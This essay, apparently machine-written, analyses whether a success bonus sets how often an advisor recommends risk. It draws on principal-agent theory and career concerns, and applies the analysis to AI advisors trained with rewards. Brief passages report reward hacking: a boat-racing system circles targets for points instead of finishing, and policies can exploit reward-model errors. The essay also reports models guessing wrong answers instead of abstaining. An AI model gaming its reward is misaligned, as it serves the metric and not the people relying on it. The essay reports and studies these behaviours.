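# Can a bonus for successful recommendations set how often an AI advisor recommends risk?

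## What does it mean to pay an AI advisor for success?

A success bonus is a payment that an advisor receives only when a client follows the advisor's risky recommendation and it works out. Economists study such payments in the theory of expert advice, which deals with people who know more than their clients and have their own interests. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) built a mathematical model in which the size of the bonus determines how often the advisor recommends risk. Bonus sizes and achievable frequencies correspond one to one.

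The economists' advisors are people, such as doctors, analysts, and members of regulatory committees. But developers now train AI systems that give advice, and much of this training uses a numerical reward. A reward that depends on success is much like a bonus, which raises the question of whether the economists' result also applies to AI advisors.

### An advisor with two options

Suppose a system advises a hospital on whether to give each patient with a certain illness a new treatment or the standard one. The new treatment is the risky recommendation, and if the hospital follows it, everyone can see afterwards whether the treatment succeeded. The standard treatment is the safe recommendation, and if the hospital follows that, nobody finds out how the new treatment would have gone. Lukyanov and Vlasova build this asymmetry into their model, where safe advice produces no informative outcome.

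The advisor has analysed scans, laboratory values and case notes that the hospital's managers have not, and this private evidence is called the signal. The advisor uses the signal to estimate the success probability, p, which is the chance that the new treatment will succeed in this patient. It recommends the new treatment when p is above a cutoff, c, and the standard treatment otherwise. A single cutoff is enough to describe the advisor's behaviour because the appeal of the risky recommendation rises steadily with p, while the appeal of the safe one does not depend on p.

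Two quantities describe the advisor's observable behavior. The risk rate, q, is the share of all cases in which it recommends the risky action; economists call this the experimentation rate. The hit rate is the share of its risky recommendations that succeed. Lowering the cutoff for recommending risk raises the risk rate but reduces the hit rate. Suppose the system sees 1,000 patients, its success probabilities are accurate, and they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a cutoff of 0.6, it recommends the new treatment to 400 patients and about 320 of them do well, so q is 40% and the hit rate is 80%. With a cutoff of 0.4, it recommends the treatment to 600 patients and about 420 do well, so q rises to 60%. There are 100 more successes, but the hit rate falls to 70% because the additional 200 patients had, on average, only a 50% chance of success.

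Whether either number is too high or too low depends on the hospital. A hospital will want a high cutoff if its standard treatment is reasonable and it fears dangerous side effects, and a low cutoff if its standard treatment hardly works. Either way, the hospital has a risk rate it would like to see, but it cannot impose that rate patient by patient because it does not see p.

### Pay and reputation

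Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (the hospital) hands a decision, or the preparation of one, to an agent (the advisor) who has better information and partly different interests. The principal cannot check whether the agent used that information well. It can only observe results, which also depend on luck, so any payment based on results rewards luck as well as judgement. The success bonus, written b, is a simple contract of this kind. The advisor receives b only if the hospital follows a risky recommendation and the treatment succeeds. The bonus need not be money. In the revised version of their paper, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026) also count public recognition or a promotion as a bonus, provided it depends on success.

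An advisor has an incentive even before anyone offers a bonus, though. People judge an advisor's ability by how the advice turned out, and those judgements decide who gets the next job and at what wage. An advisor's interest in these judgements is called career concerns. In the standard treatment, *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmström (1999) argued that every investment is risky even for a manager on a fixed salary, because it also tests the manager's talent. In one of his examples, a talented manager privately sees a project's probability of success, p, while an untalented one succeeds half the time whatever the project. The firm gains as much from a success as it loses from a failure, so it wants every project with p above 50%. Suppose the firm initially sees a 50% chance that the manager is talented, and expects the manager to follow its wishes. By Holmström's formulas, a success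 then raises that belief to 60%, while a failure cuts it to 33%. If future wages are proportional to the belief, the manager breaks even only at a p of 62.5%. The manager therefore keeps quiet about projects with p between 50% and 62.5%, which are good for the firm but bad for the manager's career.

The problem gets worse once the firm expects this caution. If the firm believes a manager invests only in very promising projects, a failure makes the manager look even weaker. That is a reason to be still more cautious, and in Holmström's example the manager ends up not investing at all. Holmström did not think the problem was this severe in real firms, and gave several reasons why it may be milder. He concluded that career motives can help as well as harm, depending on how closely the manager's interest in reputation matches the firm's interest in profit.

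So reputation already acts as an incentive, and a bonus adds to it. In *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, Gibbons and Murphy (1991) argued that employers should therefore get the total incentive right, combining the implicit incentive from the career with the explicit incentive from the contract. Young managers need less explicit incentive because they have many years to benefit from a good reputation, while managers close to retirement need the most. Gibbons and Murphy found support for this in how closely chief executives' pay followed their companies' stock performance.

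Lukyanov and Vlasova's model has the same two layers. A visible success raises the advisor's reputation and earns the bonus, while a visible failure lowers the reputation. In the 2025 version, safe advice leaves it unchanged. Their central finding, which they call reputational conservatism, is that if the harm from failure relative to the gain from success grows with an advisor's reputation, respected advisors will demand stronger evidence before they recommend risk. They will recommend it less often, and a larger share of their risky recommendations will succeed, as with the hospital system when its cutoff is 0.6 instead of 0.4. The proposed remedy is the bonus, which makes success more attractive, so the advisor accepts weaker evidence, the cutoff falls and the risk rate rises. A principal could also offer failure protection, a payment after a failed risky recommendation that offsets the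 harm to the advisor's reputation.

Lukyanov and Vlasova make the stronger claim that the relation between bonus and risk rate is one-to-one, so a principal can reach a target rate by adjusting only the bonus, without estimating the whole model. Their theory covers a single recommendation, and they did not test it on data.

### Reward as a kind of pay

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a person or program gives it a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. After many thousands of rounds, the model has a different policy, which is the set of probabilities it uses to choose actions in each situation. For example, a policy might recommend the new treatment with probability 0.9 for one kind of patient and 0.2 for another.

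The true outcome is often a poor source of reward. It may take a year to learn whether a treatment worked, which is too long to wait for each answer during training. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on ratings or past outcomes to predict the reward, and use its predictions instead. These predictions contain errors, which a policy can learn to exploit during training. Partly for that reason, developers commonly add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. It is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the starting model recommended the new treatment to a third of some group of patients, and the reward is highest for recommending it to all of them, the penalty can keep the trained policy somewhere in between.

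With these pieces the two settings can be laid side by side.

| Advice for pay | Training with a reward |
|---|---|
| The principal, who wants good advice | The developer |
| The advisor | The policy |
| The contract | The reward rule, which fixes the reward for each outcome |
| The success bonus b | Extra reward when a risky recommendation succeeds |
| The private signal and the p drawn from it | The model's internal confidence |
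| The advisor's reputation and career | Nothing, unless the developer or the raters supply it |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare reward functions with contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Lawyers and economists have long accepted that almost no contract covers every situation, because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes time, and some things that matter cannot be proved in court. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system found that it could collect points by circling around the targets, and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such faults are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward, much as economists look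 for the best incomplete contract.

To pay a bonus for success, the hospital needs a definition of success that somebody can check. If the contract counts a patient as a success when the hospital discharges them within a week, the advisor's p will in effect become the probability of discharge within a week. A reward rule also needs a checkable definition, and it must be precise enough for a program to compute or for raters to apply consistently thousands of times.

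The comparison with a human advisor is weaker in other respects. A human advisor wants the bonus for what it will buy and reacts as soon as it is offered. A model in training doesn't spend its reward, which is an input to the procedure that changes its policy. When training stops, the policy stays fixed even if someone keeps scoring the recommendations, so the developer has to train the model again to change the policy, not just announce a larger bonus.

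The AI's lack of a career matters more for this result. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, the advisor holds back because a visible failure damages its reputation, and the cutoff lies where this concern balances the pull of the bonus. Without a career, an advisor paid only a bonus for success has no reason to hold back, since it loses nothing when a recommendation fails. By Gibbons and Murphy's reasoning, an AI model is like a manager on the last day before retirement, so explicit rewards have to supply all of the incentive. A developer can replace career concerns with, for instance, a deduction for failed recommendations or raters who mark the AI model down after a visible mistake. Whether these have the same effect as reputation has to be worked out mathematically.

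Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether a model has interests at all. They note that human agents have their own wishes and need a reason to serve the principal, whereas the designer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle the two share it. They answer that this difference shrinks once a system is trained on a reward that departs from what people value, because the system then does well by its own measure while doing less well by theirs. They call such systems "weakly strategic". This weak sense of strategy is enough for a success bonus, because the comparison requires only that training moves the policy towards whatever earns more reward, not that the model wants money or anything else.

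An AI advisor's internal confidence is less well defined than p in the economic model, where p is a definite number that the advisor knows and acts on. A language model assigns probabilities to its next words and can state a confidence when a user asks, but these may not match each other or how often the model is right.

### How often leading models guess

A model chooses between risk and safety whenever it is asked a factual question. Answering is the risky action because the answer may turn out to be wrong. Declining to answer, or abstaining, is the safe action because it doesn't reveal whether the model would have been right. A model will mislead people who rely on it if it answers every question, but it will be of little use if it abstains at the slightest doubt.

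The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this behaviour with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and counts an abstention as zero. Under that scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever p is above one half. The firm also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave figures from late October of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

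These figures leave out the questions that the models answered correctly, so they are not yet risk rates. Suppose two models each get half of all questions right. If the first guesses on 59% of the rest, it answers about 80% of all questions, with a hit rate of 63%. If the second guesses on 4% of the rest, it answers 52% of all questions, with a hit rate of 96%. The real models differ in how much they know, so their figures will differ from these, but users would notice a gap of about this size.

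How much a model knows does not explain its rate of guessing in any simple way. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate of the four, yet it ranked second among all models for the accuracy of its factual answers. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points above Argon on the firm's general index, but its rate of guessing rose from 4% to 11%, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Artificial Analysis (2026) also recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy.

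Models near the top of the same rankings guess at very different rates, and the rate can change a great deal from one release to the next. Different training rewards are one possible explanation, but these figures don't show that they are the cause. The firm ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at their maximum effort setting and Carbon at high effort, and a model that knows more is left with harder questions to guess at. The developers may also have given their models different examples or instructions about when to abstain.

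A developer who wanted to choose how often an AI advisor recommends risk would benefit from a single setting that controls that rate. Whether a success bonus can be that setting depends on two questions. Does the bonus fix the rate, even for the advisor with a career whom Lukyanov and Vlasova describe? If it does, how much of that effect remains when the advisor is a trained policy and the bonus is based on a reward model's estimate of success?

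## How does a success bonus fix the rate of risky advice?

The claim that a bonus fixes the risk rate for an advisor with a career rests on a few lines of algebra. Lukyanov and Vlasova treat reputation as the public's current estimate of the chance that the advisor is highly able. The principal always accepts safe advice, but accepts risky advice only with some probability, which rises with the advisor's reputation. For example, a hospital board will more readily approve what a famous surgeon proposes. The advisor's payoff is the value of the resulting reputation in future work, plus any bonus.

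### From payoffs to a risk rate

Let S be the value that the advisor gains in reputation when a risky recommendation succeeds, and F the value lost when it fails. Both are measured against safe advice, which leaves the reputation where it was. An advisor whose risky recommendation goes ahead expects to gain p(S + b) and to lose (1 − p)F. Recommending risk therefore pays when p(S + b) is larger than (1 − p)F. The gain grows with p and the loss shrinks, so the two are equal at only one value of p, which is the cutoff:

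c = F / (S + b + F)

If G(c) is the share of cases in which p is c or lower, the risk rate is

q = 1 − G(c)

A principal with a target rate can work backwards, first finding the cutoff that leaves the right share of cases above it and then solving for the bonus:

b = F / c − S − F

A larger bonus always lowers c, and a lower c always raises q, so the mapping from bonus to rate is one-to-one, meaning no two bonuses lead to the same rate.

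If S = 1, F = 2 and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then without a bonus the cutoff is 2/3 and the advisor recommends risk in a third of cases. A bonus of 1 lowers the cutoff to 1/2 and raises the risk rate to 50%, and a bonus of 2 raises it to 60%. Each further increase in the bonus adds less. A risk rate of 90% takes a bonus of 17, because the advisor must then be willing to recommend actions that succeed only one time in ten, and those rarely earn the bonus.

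The mapping also needs finely graded evidence. Suppose the advisor relies on a lab test with three equally common results, which put p at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Every bonus below 1 then gives a risk rate of one third, and every bonus between 1 and about 3.7 gives two thirds. No bonus reliably produces 50%. Lukyanov and Vlasova exclude this case by assuming a continuous signal.

### Which targets are within reach

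In the first example, a target of 20% requires a cutoff of 0.8. The formula then gives a bonus of −0.5, which means the principal would have to charge the advisor for every success.

In the November 2025 revision of a paper they first posted that September, Lukyanov and Vlasova state that a unique bonus exists for every target rate of risky advice between 0 and 1. That cannot be right for low targets, because their model doesn't allow a negative bonus. In the rewritten version that the Toulouse School of Economics published in February 2026, they restrict the result to targets above the rate the advisor would choose without a bonus. A success bonus can therefore raise the rate of risky advice but not lower it, so a hospital that finds its advisor reckless needs a different instrument.

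### What the principal has to know

Lukyanov and Vlasova claim that a principal doesn't need to estimate the whole model, but whether this is true depends on how the principal looks for the right bonus.

Suppose the advisor moves to a hospital where the new treatment suits more of the patients, so that high values of p are more common and G(p) = p². A bonus of 1 still puts the cutoff at 1/2, but now only a quarter of the cases fall below it, so the risk rate is 75% instead of 50%. The principal would again need a negative bonus, about −0.17, to bring the rate down to 50%. Only the patients differ between the two hospitals. The bonus therefore determines how strong the evidence must be, but the risk rate also depends on the mix of cases.

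To calculate the right bonus, a principal needs to know G. Lukyanov and Vlasova say this in a remark in the November text, and add that the principal could instead use the distribution of the signal together with the rule that turns signals into probabilities. The principal also needs S and F. In the 2026 version, the bonus formula contains the value of the advisor's reputation after each possible event and the probability that risky advice goes ahead, so the principal needs to know most of the model.

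Trial and error requires far less information. A principal who sees too little risky advice can raise the bonus and check the rate again later, without learning G. This is slow, because chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about five percentage points over 100 recommendations, so telling 50% from 60% with confidence takes a few hundred cases at each bonus. The mix of cases must also stay the same during that time, and Lukyanov and Vlasova advise principals to recalibrate periodically as diagnostic methods improve. Trial and error also depends on a larger bonus always leading to a higher rate, which is the weakest part of the theory.

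### Why respected advisors need a larger bonus

Reputation enters the formula through S and F. If a little-known advisor has S = 1 and F = 1, the cutoff without a bonus is 1/2. If a respected colleague has the same S but an F of 2, the colleague's cutoff is 2/3, and a bonus of 1 lowers it to 1/2. The bonus needed for a given risk rate therefore depends on the advisor's reputation, and a hospital that pays all its advisors the same bonus will see different risk rates among them.

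The formula gives reputational conservatism only if F grows by a larger percentage than S + b as reputation rises. Lukyanov and Vlasova make an assumption to this effect, which they call relative diagnosticity. They also give a counterexample in which the gain from success grows faster and respected advisors take more risk.

Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a belief, lends some support to the condition. If safe advice leaves the advisor's reputation unchanged, the reputations that follow risky advice must average to its starting reputation. An advisor whose risky advice succeeds 80% of the time therefore loses four times as much reputation from a failure as it gains from a success, because successes are four times as common. More respected advisors should succeed more often, so their loss from a failure should be larger relative to their gain from a success.

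This argument is more reliable than the derivation in the appendix to the November text, which mistakenly has the reputation after a failure fall as the initial reputation rises. Under Bayes' rule, the two rise together when the cutoff is held fixed.

A bonus can also make advisors with the strongest reputations less conservative instead of more. Suppose able advisors have a hit rate of 80% and less able ones 60%, and the advisor values every point of reputation equally. With a bonus worth five percentage points of reputation, the cutoff is 0.58 for an advisor whom the public thinks 50% likely to be able, 0.53 at 90%, and 0.16 at 99%. When the public is almost certain that an advisor is able, one failure hardly changes its opinion, so the bonus outweighs the risk to reputation. Without the bonus, the cutoff would rise from 0.70 to 0.80 over the same range.

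### When the principal can veto the advice

Many organisations put a committee between the advisor and the decision, which Lukyanov and Vlasova call gatekeeping. In the November version of their paper, stricter gatekeeping leaves the cutoff unchanged, so the advisor recommends risk as often as before, but the organisation acts on those recommendations less often. In the 2026 version, stricter gatekeeping raises the cutoff, so the advisor also recommends risk less often.

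The difference comes from what the advisor receives after a veto. Let m be the probability that risky advice goes ahead, and R the value of the advisor's current reputation. In the November text, an advisor whose advice is vetoed keeps R. The chance of going ahead then multiplies both the possible gain and the possible loss, so m cancels out of the comparison with safe advice. In the 2026 payoff formula, the term for vetoed advice is missing, which amounts to giving the advisor nothing after a veto, while safe advice still earns the full value of the reputation. The cutoff becomes

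c = (F + R(1 − m)/m) / (S + b + F)

With S = 1, F = 2, R = 2, a bonus of 1 and p spread evenly, the risk rate is 50% if every recommendation goes ahead. If the committee vetoes one in five, the rate falls to 37.5%. If it vetoes half, the cutoff reaches 1 and the advisor never recommends risk. At that veto rate, any bonus between 0 and 1 gives a risk rate of zero, so the mapping between bonus and risk rate is not one-to-one, although the 2026 version states that it is for every reputation.

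The November payoff is easier to defend. If nobody tries a treatment, nobody learns whether it would have worked, so there is no obvious reason for the advisor's reputation to become worthless. The 2026 formula is also odd because adding the same amount to the value of every possible reputation changes the advice, even though it doesn't change what the advisor could gain or lose from a success or a failure.

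Real vetoes could still move the cutoff, because some observers may treat a low approval rate as a sign of strict standards, a case the November text raises in a footnote. But in the basic November model, a principal can use the bonus to set how often the advisor proposes risk and, independently, the committee to set how often the organisation takes it.

### Reputation depends on what people expect

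So far S and F have been fixed numbers, and both versions of the proof hold them fixed while the bonus changes. But S and F describe how the public reacts to a success or a failure, which depends on how selective the public thinks the advisor is. A failure is damaging for an advisor who recommends risk only on strong evidence, but much less revealing about one who recommends it almost every time. If a larger bonus leads the advisor to recommend risk more often, and the public knows this, S and F will also change.

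Lukyanov and Vlasova define an equilibrium as a situation in which the advisor's cutoff is the best choice given the public's beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the cutoff by Bayes' rule. In the appendix to the November text, the formulas for reputation after success and failure contain the cutoff, but the proof of the one-to-one mapping leaves this dependence out. The proof shows how an advisor would respond to a larger bonus if public expectations stayed the same. That may describe the first few weeks after a secret change in the contract, but not a lasting arrangement that everyone understands.

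A related model lets us calculate how much this matters. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) made the same one-to-one claim for success bonuses in *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias*. Their 2026 rewrite, *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, uses a signal simple enough that the beliefs can be worked out by hand. The risky action would succeed in half of all cases. The advisor's signal is a number between 0 and 1, and high numbers are more common when the action would succeed. A precision between 0 and 1 measures how strong this tendency is, and able advisors have a higher precision than others. Neither the advisor nor the public knows whether the advisor is able.

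The following figures are not in the paper but come from its formulas, with a precision of 0.8 for able advisors and 0.2 for the others, an even chance of being able, and an advisor who cares only about reputation and the bonus. Reputation counts one for one, so a bonus of 0.04 is worth four percentage points of reputation. If the advisor recommends risk whenever the signal is above z, the risk rate is 1 − z, since signals are spread evenly, and the cutoff on the success probability is c = 0.25 + 0.5z. By Bayes' rule,

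S = 0.15z / (1 + 0.5z)

F = 0.15z / (1 − 0.5z)

Both shrink to zero as z does. An advisor who always recommends risk succeeds half the time regardless of ability, so the outcomes carry no information about it. Putting these values into b = F/c − S − F gives the bonus that each risk rate requires:

b = [0.075z(1 − z) / (1 − 0.25z²)] / (0.25 + 0.5z)

The same bonus can be consistent with several risk rates, because the bonus required for a given rate first rises with the rate and then falls. It rises from 0.022 for a rate of 20% to 0.040 for 50%, peaks just below 0.042 at about 61%, and falls to 0.035 for 80% and 0.023 for 90%. A bonus of 0.04 is therefore consistent with a risk rate of either 50% or about 71%. It is also consistent with 100%, because if everyone expects the advisor always to recommend risk, outcomes don't affect reputation, and even the smallest bonus makes risk worth recommending.

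The 71% rate would not last. If the public came to expect 75%, a bonus of only 0.038 would be needed to sustain that rate, so an advisor who receives 0.04 would recommend risk even more often, and the rate would climb towards 100%. If the public expected 65%, which needs a bonus of 0.041, the advisor would become more cautious and the rate would drift down to 50%. The 50% rate is stable because the rate would return to it after a small change in either direction. By the same reasoning, no rate between about 61% and 100% would last.

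If the principal doubles the bonus from 0.04 to 0.08, the equilibrium risk rate rises to 100%. With S and F fixed at their values for a 50% rate, 0.06 and 0.10, the formula predicts a rise to only 67%. But once the public expects 67%, successes and failures affect reputation less, and the advisor's best response is a rate of 84%. Once the public expects 84%, the best response is to recommend risk every time.

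At the other extreme, an advisor with no bonus ends up never recommending risk if the public starts out expecting some caution. The public judges each outcome by the average p of all the recommended cases, and the least promising of these has a p below that average. The advisor therefore expects to lose reputation by recommending that case and drops it, which raises the average for the rest. Holmström's manager stopped investing for the same reason.

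The 2025 paper already contained evidence against its proposition that a higher bonus always goes with a higher rate of risky advice. Lukyanov and colleagues calculated the bonus required for several target rates in an example with normally distributed signals, letting the beliefs change with the cutoff. The required bonus fell as the target rose, from 0.160 for a 20% rate to 0.022 for a 50% rate, and an 80% rate required a charge of 0.423. They remarked only that the bonus may become negative when the advisor gains a lot of reputation from recommending risk.

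Economists already knew this kind of feedback from models of effort. In *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (Gan and Li, 2025), a worker can make an effort or shirk, and receives a bonus if the project succeeds. If effort helps talented workers more than others, success is a sign of talent only if other employers believe the worker made an effort. A worker they expect to shirk gains less reputation from success, and so has less reason to make an effort. A bonus just large enough to motivate a worker who is expected to make an effort is therefore too small for one who is expected to shirk. Gan and Li credit Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) with the first example of such multiple equilibria. Gibbons and Murphy's model doesn't have them, because effort in that model doesn't change how much a result reveals about ability.

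The employer in Gan and Li's model can solve the problem by paying enough to overcome the worst possible expectation. Privately offering similar workers different bonuses costs less, because those with high bonuses will certainly make an effort, which raises what outsiders expect of the whole group and gives the others more reputation to protect. But this employer wants as much effort as possible from everyone, whereas a principal who wants a risk rate of 50% can easily pay too much. In the example above, no positive bonus rules out a rate of 100%.

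### A stake in the outcome

The bonus again determines how often the advisor recommends risk if the advisor has something to lose that doesn't depend on public beliefs. A doctor cares whether the patient gets better, and an executive may own shares in the company. Lukyanov and colleagues give the advisor such a material stake in their 2026 version. In the case calculated here, the advisor gains 0.4 from a success and loses 0.4 from a failure, in addition to any bonus or change in reputation.

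| Risk rate | Bonus required without a stake | Bonus required with a stake of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.022 | −0.16 |
| 40% | 0.036 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.040 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.035 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.023 | 0.56 |

With the stake, the required bonus rises steadily with the rate of risky advice, so each bonus again leads to one rate. Without any bonus, the advisor recommends risk in about 45% of cases, and lower rates would need a charge for success, as in the 2026 version of Lukyanov and Vlasova's result. The advisor now needs a bonus of 0.8 to always recommend risk. The stake works because the advisor still loses 0.4 after a failure, even when the public has stopped drawing conclusions from it. In this example, any stake above about 0.04 would make the required bonus rise steadily.

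When the advisor has a stake, the principal must change the bonus more to shift the rate of risky advice. Raising the rate from 50% to 60% takes an extra 0.09 in bonus with the stake and less than 0.002 without it. A small error in the bonus therefore matters much less when the advisor has a stake.

Lukyanov and colleagues proved a uniqueness theorem in this setting for failure protection rather than a success bonus, and they also find failure protection cheaper. For a target rate above the one the advisor would choose unpaid, they calculate a payment after failure that makes the advisor indifferent at the target cutoff. They show that, under this payment, no other pattern of advice with both risky and safe recommendations can be an equilibrium, even if the advisor randomizes or follows a rule without a cutoff.

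The proof has two steps. First, the advisor's own gain from success must outweigh any harm that a success could do to the advisor's reputation. A success could do harm if the public believed that the advisor recommended risk only on weak evidence, because it would then suggest that the advisor had misread the evidence. In the example, the gain must exceed 0.3, which a stake of 0.4 satisfies. In every equilibrium with both kinds of advice, the advisor then recommends risk only above a cutoff. Second, the failure protection that a cutoff requires falls steadily as the cutoff rises, so a given payment is consistent with only one cutoff.

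The theorem assumes that the advisor and the organisation would agree on which risks are worth taking if reputation played no part, and that some of the advisor's evidence supports taking the risk by that standard and some does not. Lukyanov and colleagues also consider a principal who can pay only a limited amount after a failure and makes up the rest with a success bonus. Their uniqueness result still holds when that limit is zero and the bonus is the whole payment. Under these conditions, the one-to-one mapping between the bonus and the rate of risky advice therefore holds for targets above the unpaid rate.

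The argument so far does not cover advisors who always give the same advice. If an advisor never recommends risk, the public has no experience of what a risky recommendation from that advisor means, and Bayes' rule doesn't limit what people may conclude from the first one. They might take it as a sign of incompetence, and fear of that could keep the advisor on safe advice forever. To rule this out, Lukyanov and colleagues assume that the public would attribute a surprising risky recommendation to unusually strong evidence, and they acknowledge that this is an extra assumption. Their alternative is a condition on the size of the stakes that would rule out permanent caution whatever people concluded. With the stakes used here and a target of 50%, that condition holds only narrowly, by 0.21 to 0.20.

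### Reputation changes with every outcome

A principal has to keep adjusting the bonus, because each visible success or failure changes the advisor's reputation. In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) model an advisor who serves a long series of clients, each of whom works harder on a recommended project when they trust the advisor. When a trusted advisor's project fails, the client's lack of effort is a less likely explanation, so the advisor takes more of the blame. A competent advisor's reputation tends to rise over time, and in their model the cutoff rises with it. If a hospital kept the bonus constant, its best advisors would therefore recommend the new treatment less and less often.

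This pattern is more complicated when advisors look ahead. In the November text on reputational conservatism, Lukyanov and Vlasova sketch a two-period case in which an early success improves the advisor's position in the second period. An advisor with a reputation of 0.2 recommends more risk than the one-period model predicts, one with 0.5 recommends about as much, and one with 0.8 recommends less. Newcomers want to build a record, so they may need little or no bonus to take risks.

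A larger change occurs if advisors learn how good they are. The career concerns above make advisors cautious partly because they know no more about their own ability than the public does. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* (Chen, 2015) models an agent who does know. A talented agent is more likely to succeed with the risky project, so observers take the risky choice as a sign of confidence and the safe one as a sign of weakness. Under a standard condition on how success rates depend on talent, the risky choice leaves the agent with a better reputation than the safe one even if the project fails. The agent therefore always takes too much risk, whatever the exact value of reputation.

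*Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* also has an advisor who knows their own competence, yet it predicts caution. Part of the reason is that Lukyanov and Vlasova assume safe advice leaves the advisor's reputation unchanged, whereas in Chen's model it lowers the reputation, which drives agents towards risk. The assumption is hard to reconcile with the rest of Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, where a risky recommendation can change the public's belief about the advisor before anyone sees the outcome. Safe advice must then lower the advisor's reputation whenever risky advice would raise it.

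In the formula, Chen's result makes F negative, because a failure is better for the advisor's reputation than safe advice. No cutoff then exists between 0 and 1, and an advisor who cares only about reputation and the bonus recommends risk every time, with or without the bonus. Chen suggests that not knowing one's own ability is plausible for employees whom a firm evaluates closely and often, and less plausible for the self-employed or for people with long experience. If an advisor moves from the first group to the second during a career, a success bonus that at first corrected too much caution would later reward too much risk.

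## Is a success bonus the best payment to use?

A success bonus is one of several payments that can move an advisor's cutoff. A principal could also charge for failures, or pay a fee for safe advice. Suppose that a risky recommendation brings the advisor s if it succeeds and costs the advisor f if it fails, while safe advice brings u. These amounts include changes in reputation as well as money. The advisor recommends risk when ps − (1 − p)f is larger than u, so the cutoff is

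c = (u + f) / (s + f)

Lukyanov and Vlasova's formula is the case in which s = S + b, f = F and u = 0.

Contracts with the same cutoff can cost very different amounts. Suppose an advisor with no reputation at stake sees 1,000 patients, whose chances of success with the new treatment are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One hospital pays the advisor 1 for a success, charges 1 for a failure and pays nothing for safe advice. Another pays 2 for a success, nothing for a failure and 1 for safe advice. The cutoff is 0.5 at both hospitals, so at each one the advisor recommends the new treatment to 500 patients and it succeeds in 375. The first hospital spends 250 in total, while the second spends 1,250.

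The advice is the same because the more generous hospital adds 1 to every payment. As long as success is better for the advisor than failure, the expected gain from recommending risk instead of safety is (s + f)(p − c). Two contracts with the same cutoff can therefore differ only by a fixed amount per case and by the size of s + f, which determines how much the advisor loses by choosing wrongly. A principal who wants a particular cutoff can look for the cheapest contract that produces it.

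### Why paying for failure costs less

Lukyanov and colleagues looked for the cheapest contract for an advisor whose career concerns make them too cautious. A contract can pay the advisor after a success, a failure or safe advice, but it can't charge them. The cheapest contract pays only after a failure.

For the earlier advisor with S = 1 and F = 2, a bonus of 1 lowers the cutoff from 2/3 to 1/2. A payment of 1 after a failure lowers it by the same amount, because success and failure are equally likely at p = 1/2. But the hospital offers the payment for all 500 patients above the cutoff, whose average success probability is 75%. It would pay for 375 successes or 125 failures, so failure protection costs a third as much as the bonus.

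Much of the bonus is wasted because about 278 of the 375 successes come from patients with p above 2/3, to whom the advisor would have recommended the treatment anyway. Only about 56 of the 125 failures come from those patients, and the rest come from the less promising cases that the hospital wants the advisor to add.

In general, let A be the average success probability of the cases above the cutoff c. To raise the advisor's expected payoff at the cutoff by 1, the principal must pay 1/c after each success or 1/(1 − c) after each failure. The expected cost per risky recommendation is then A/c for the success bonus and (1 − A)/(1 − c) for failure protection. Because A averages values above c, it exceeds c, so the success bonus costs more than 1 and failure protection costs less than 1. This holds for any continuous distribution of success probabilities and doesn't require the advisor to dislike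 risk. A fee for safe advice would be worse than either, because it costs money and makes the advisor more cautious.

The saving is smaller when the advisor's evidence is weak. In Lukyanov and colleagues' numerical example, the cutoff is 0.508 and the average above it is only 0.629. The expected cost per case is 0.005083 with failure protection and 0.008352 with a success bonus, a saving of about 39%. They also note that the saving depends on a fixed base salary. An employer who could cut the salary by the advisor's expected extra payments would spend the same under both contracts.

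Lukyanov and colleagues acknowledge that the idea has precedents. Meunier and Ponssard (2024) made almost the same argument about subsidies for green projects: support paid only if a project fails gives less money to projects with good prospects, which investors would have funded anyway. Manso (2011) recommended contracts that tolerate early failure and reward long-run success, but did so because innovators need room to try things out before they find what works. Lukyanov and colleagues consider a single recommendation, so their advisor has no later attempt in which to apply what it learned from a failure.

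### What failure protection does to effort and error

If the principal misjudges the advisor's career concerns, failure protection moves the cutoff further from its target than a bonus does. Suppose the hospital believes that F is 2 when it is 1. The bonus of 1 then produces a cutoff of 1/3 instead of the intended 1/2, so the advisor recommends the treatment to 67% of patients. Failure protection of 1 cancels the harm from failure, so the cutoff falls to zero and the advisor recommends the treatment to everyone.

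Failure protection also gives the advisor less reason to study the evidence than the bonus does. With F = 2 and a cutoff of 1/2, s + f is 4 under the bonus and 2 under failure protection. Suppose an advisor who skips the scans knows only that the treatment works for half of all patients. Reading the scans is then worth 0.5 per patient to the advisor under the bonus and 0.25 under failure protection. If the work costs 0.3 per patient, only the bonus makes it worthwhile. Lukyanov and colleagues leave this problem out of their model, in which the quality of the evidence depends only on ability.

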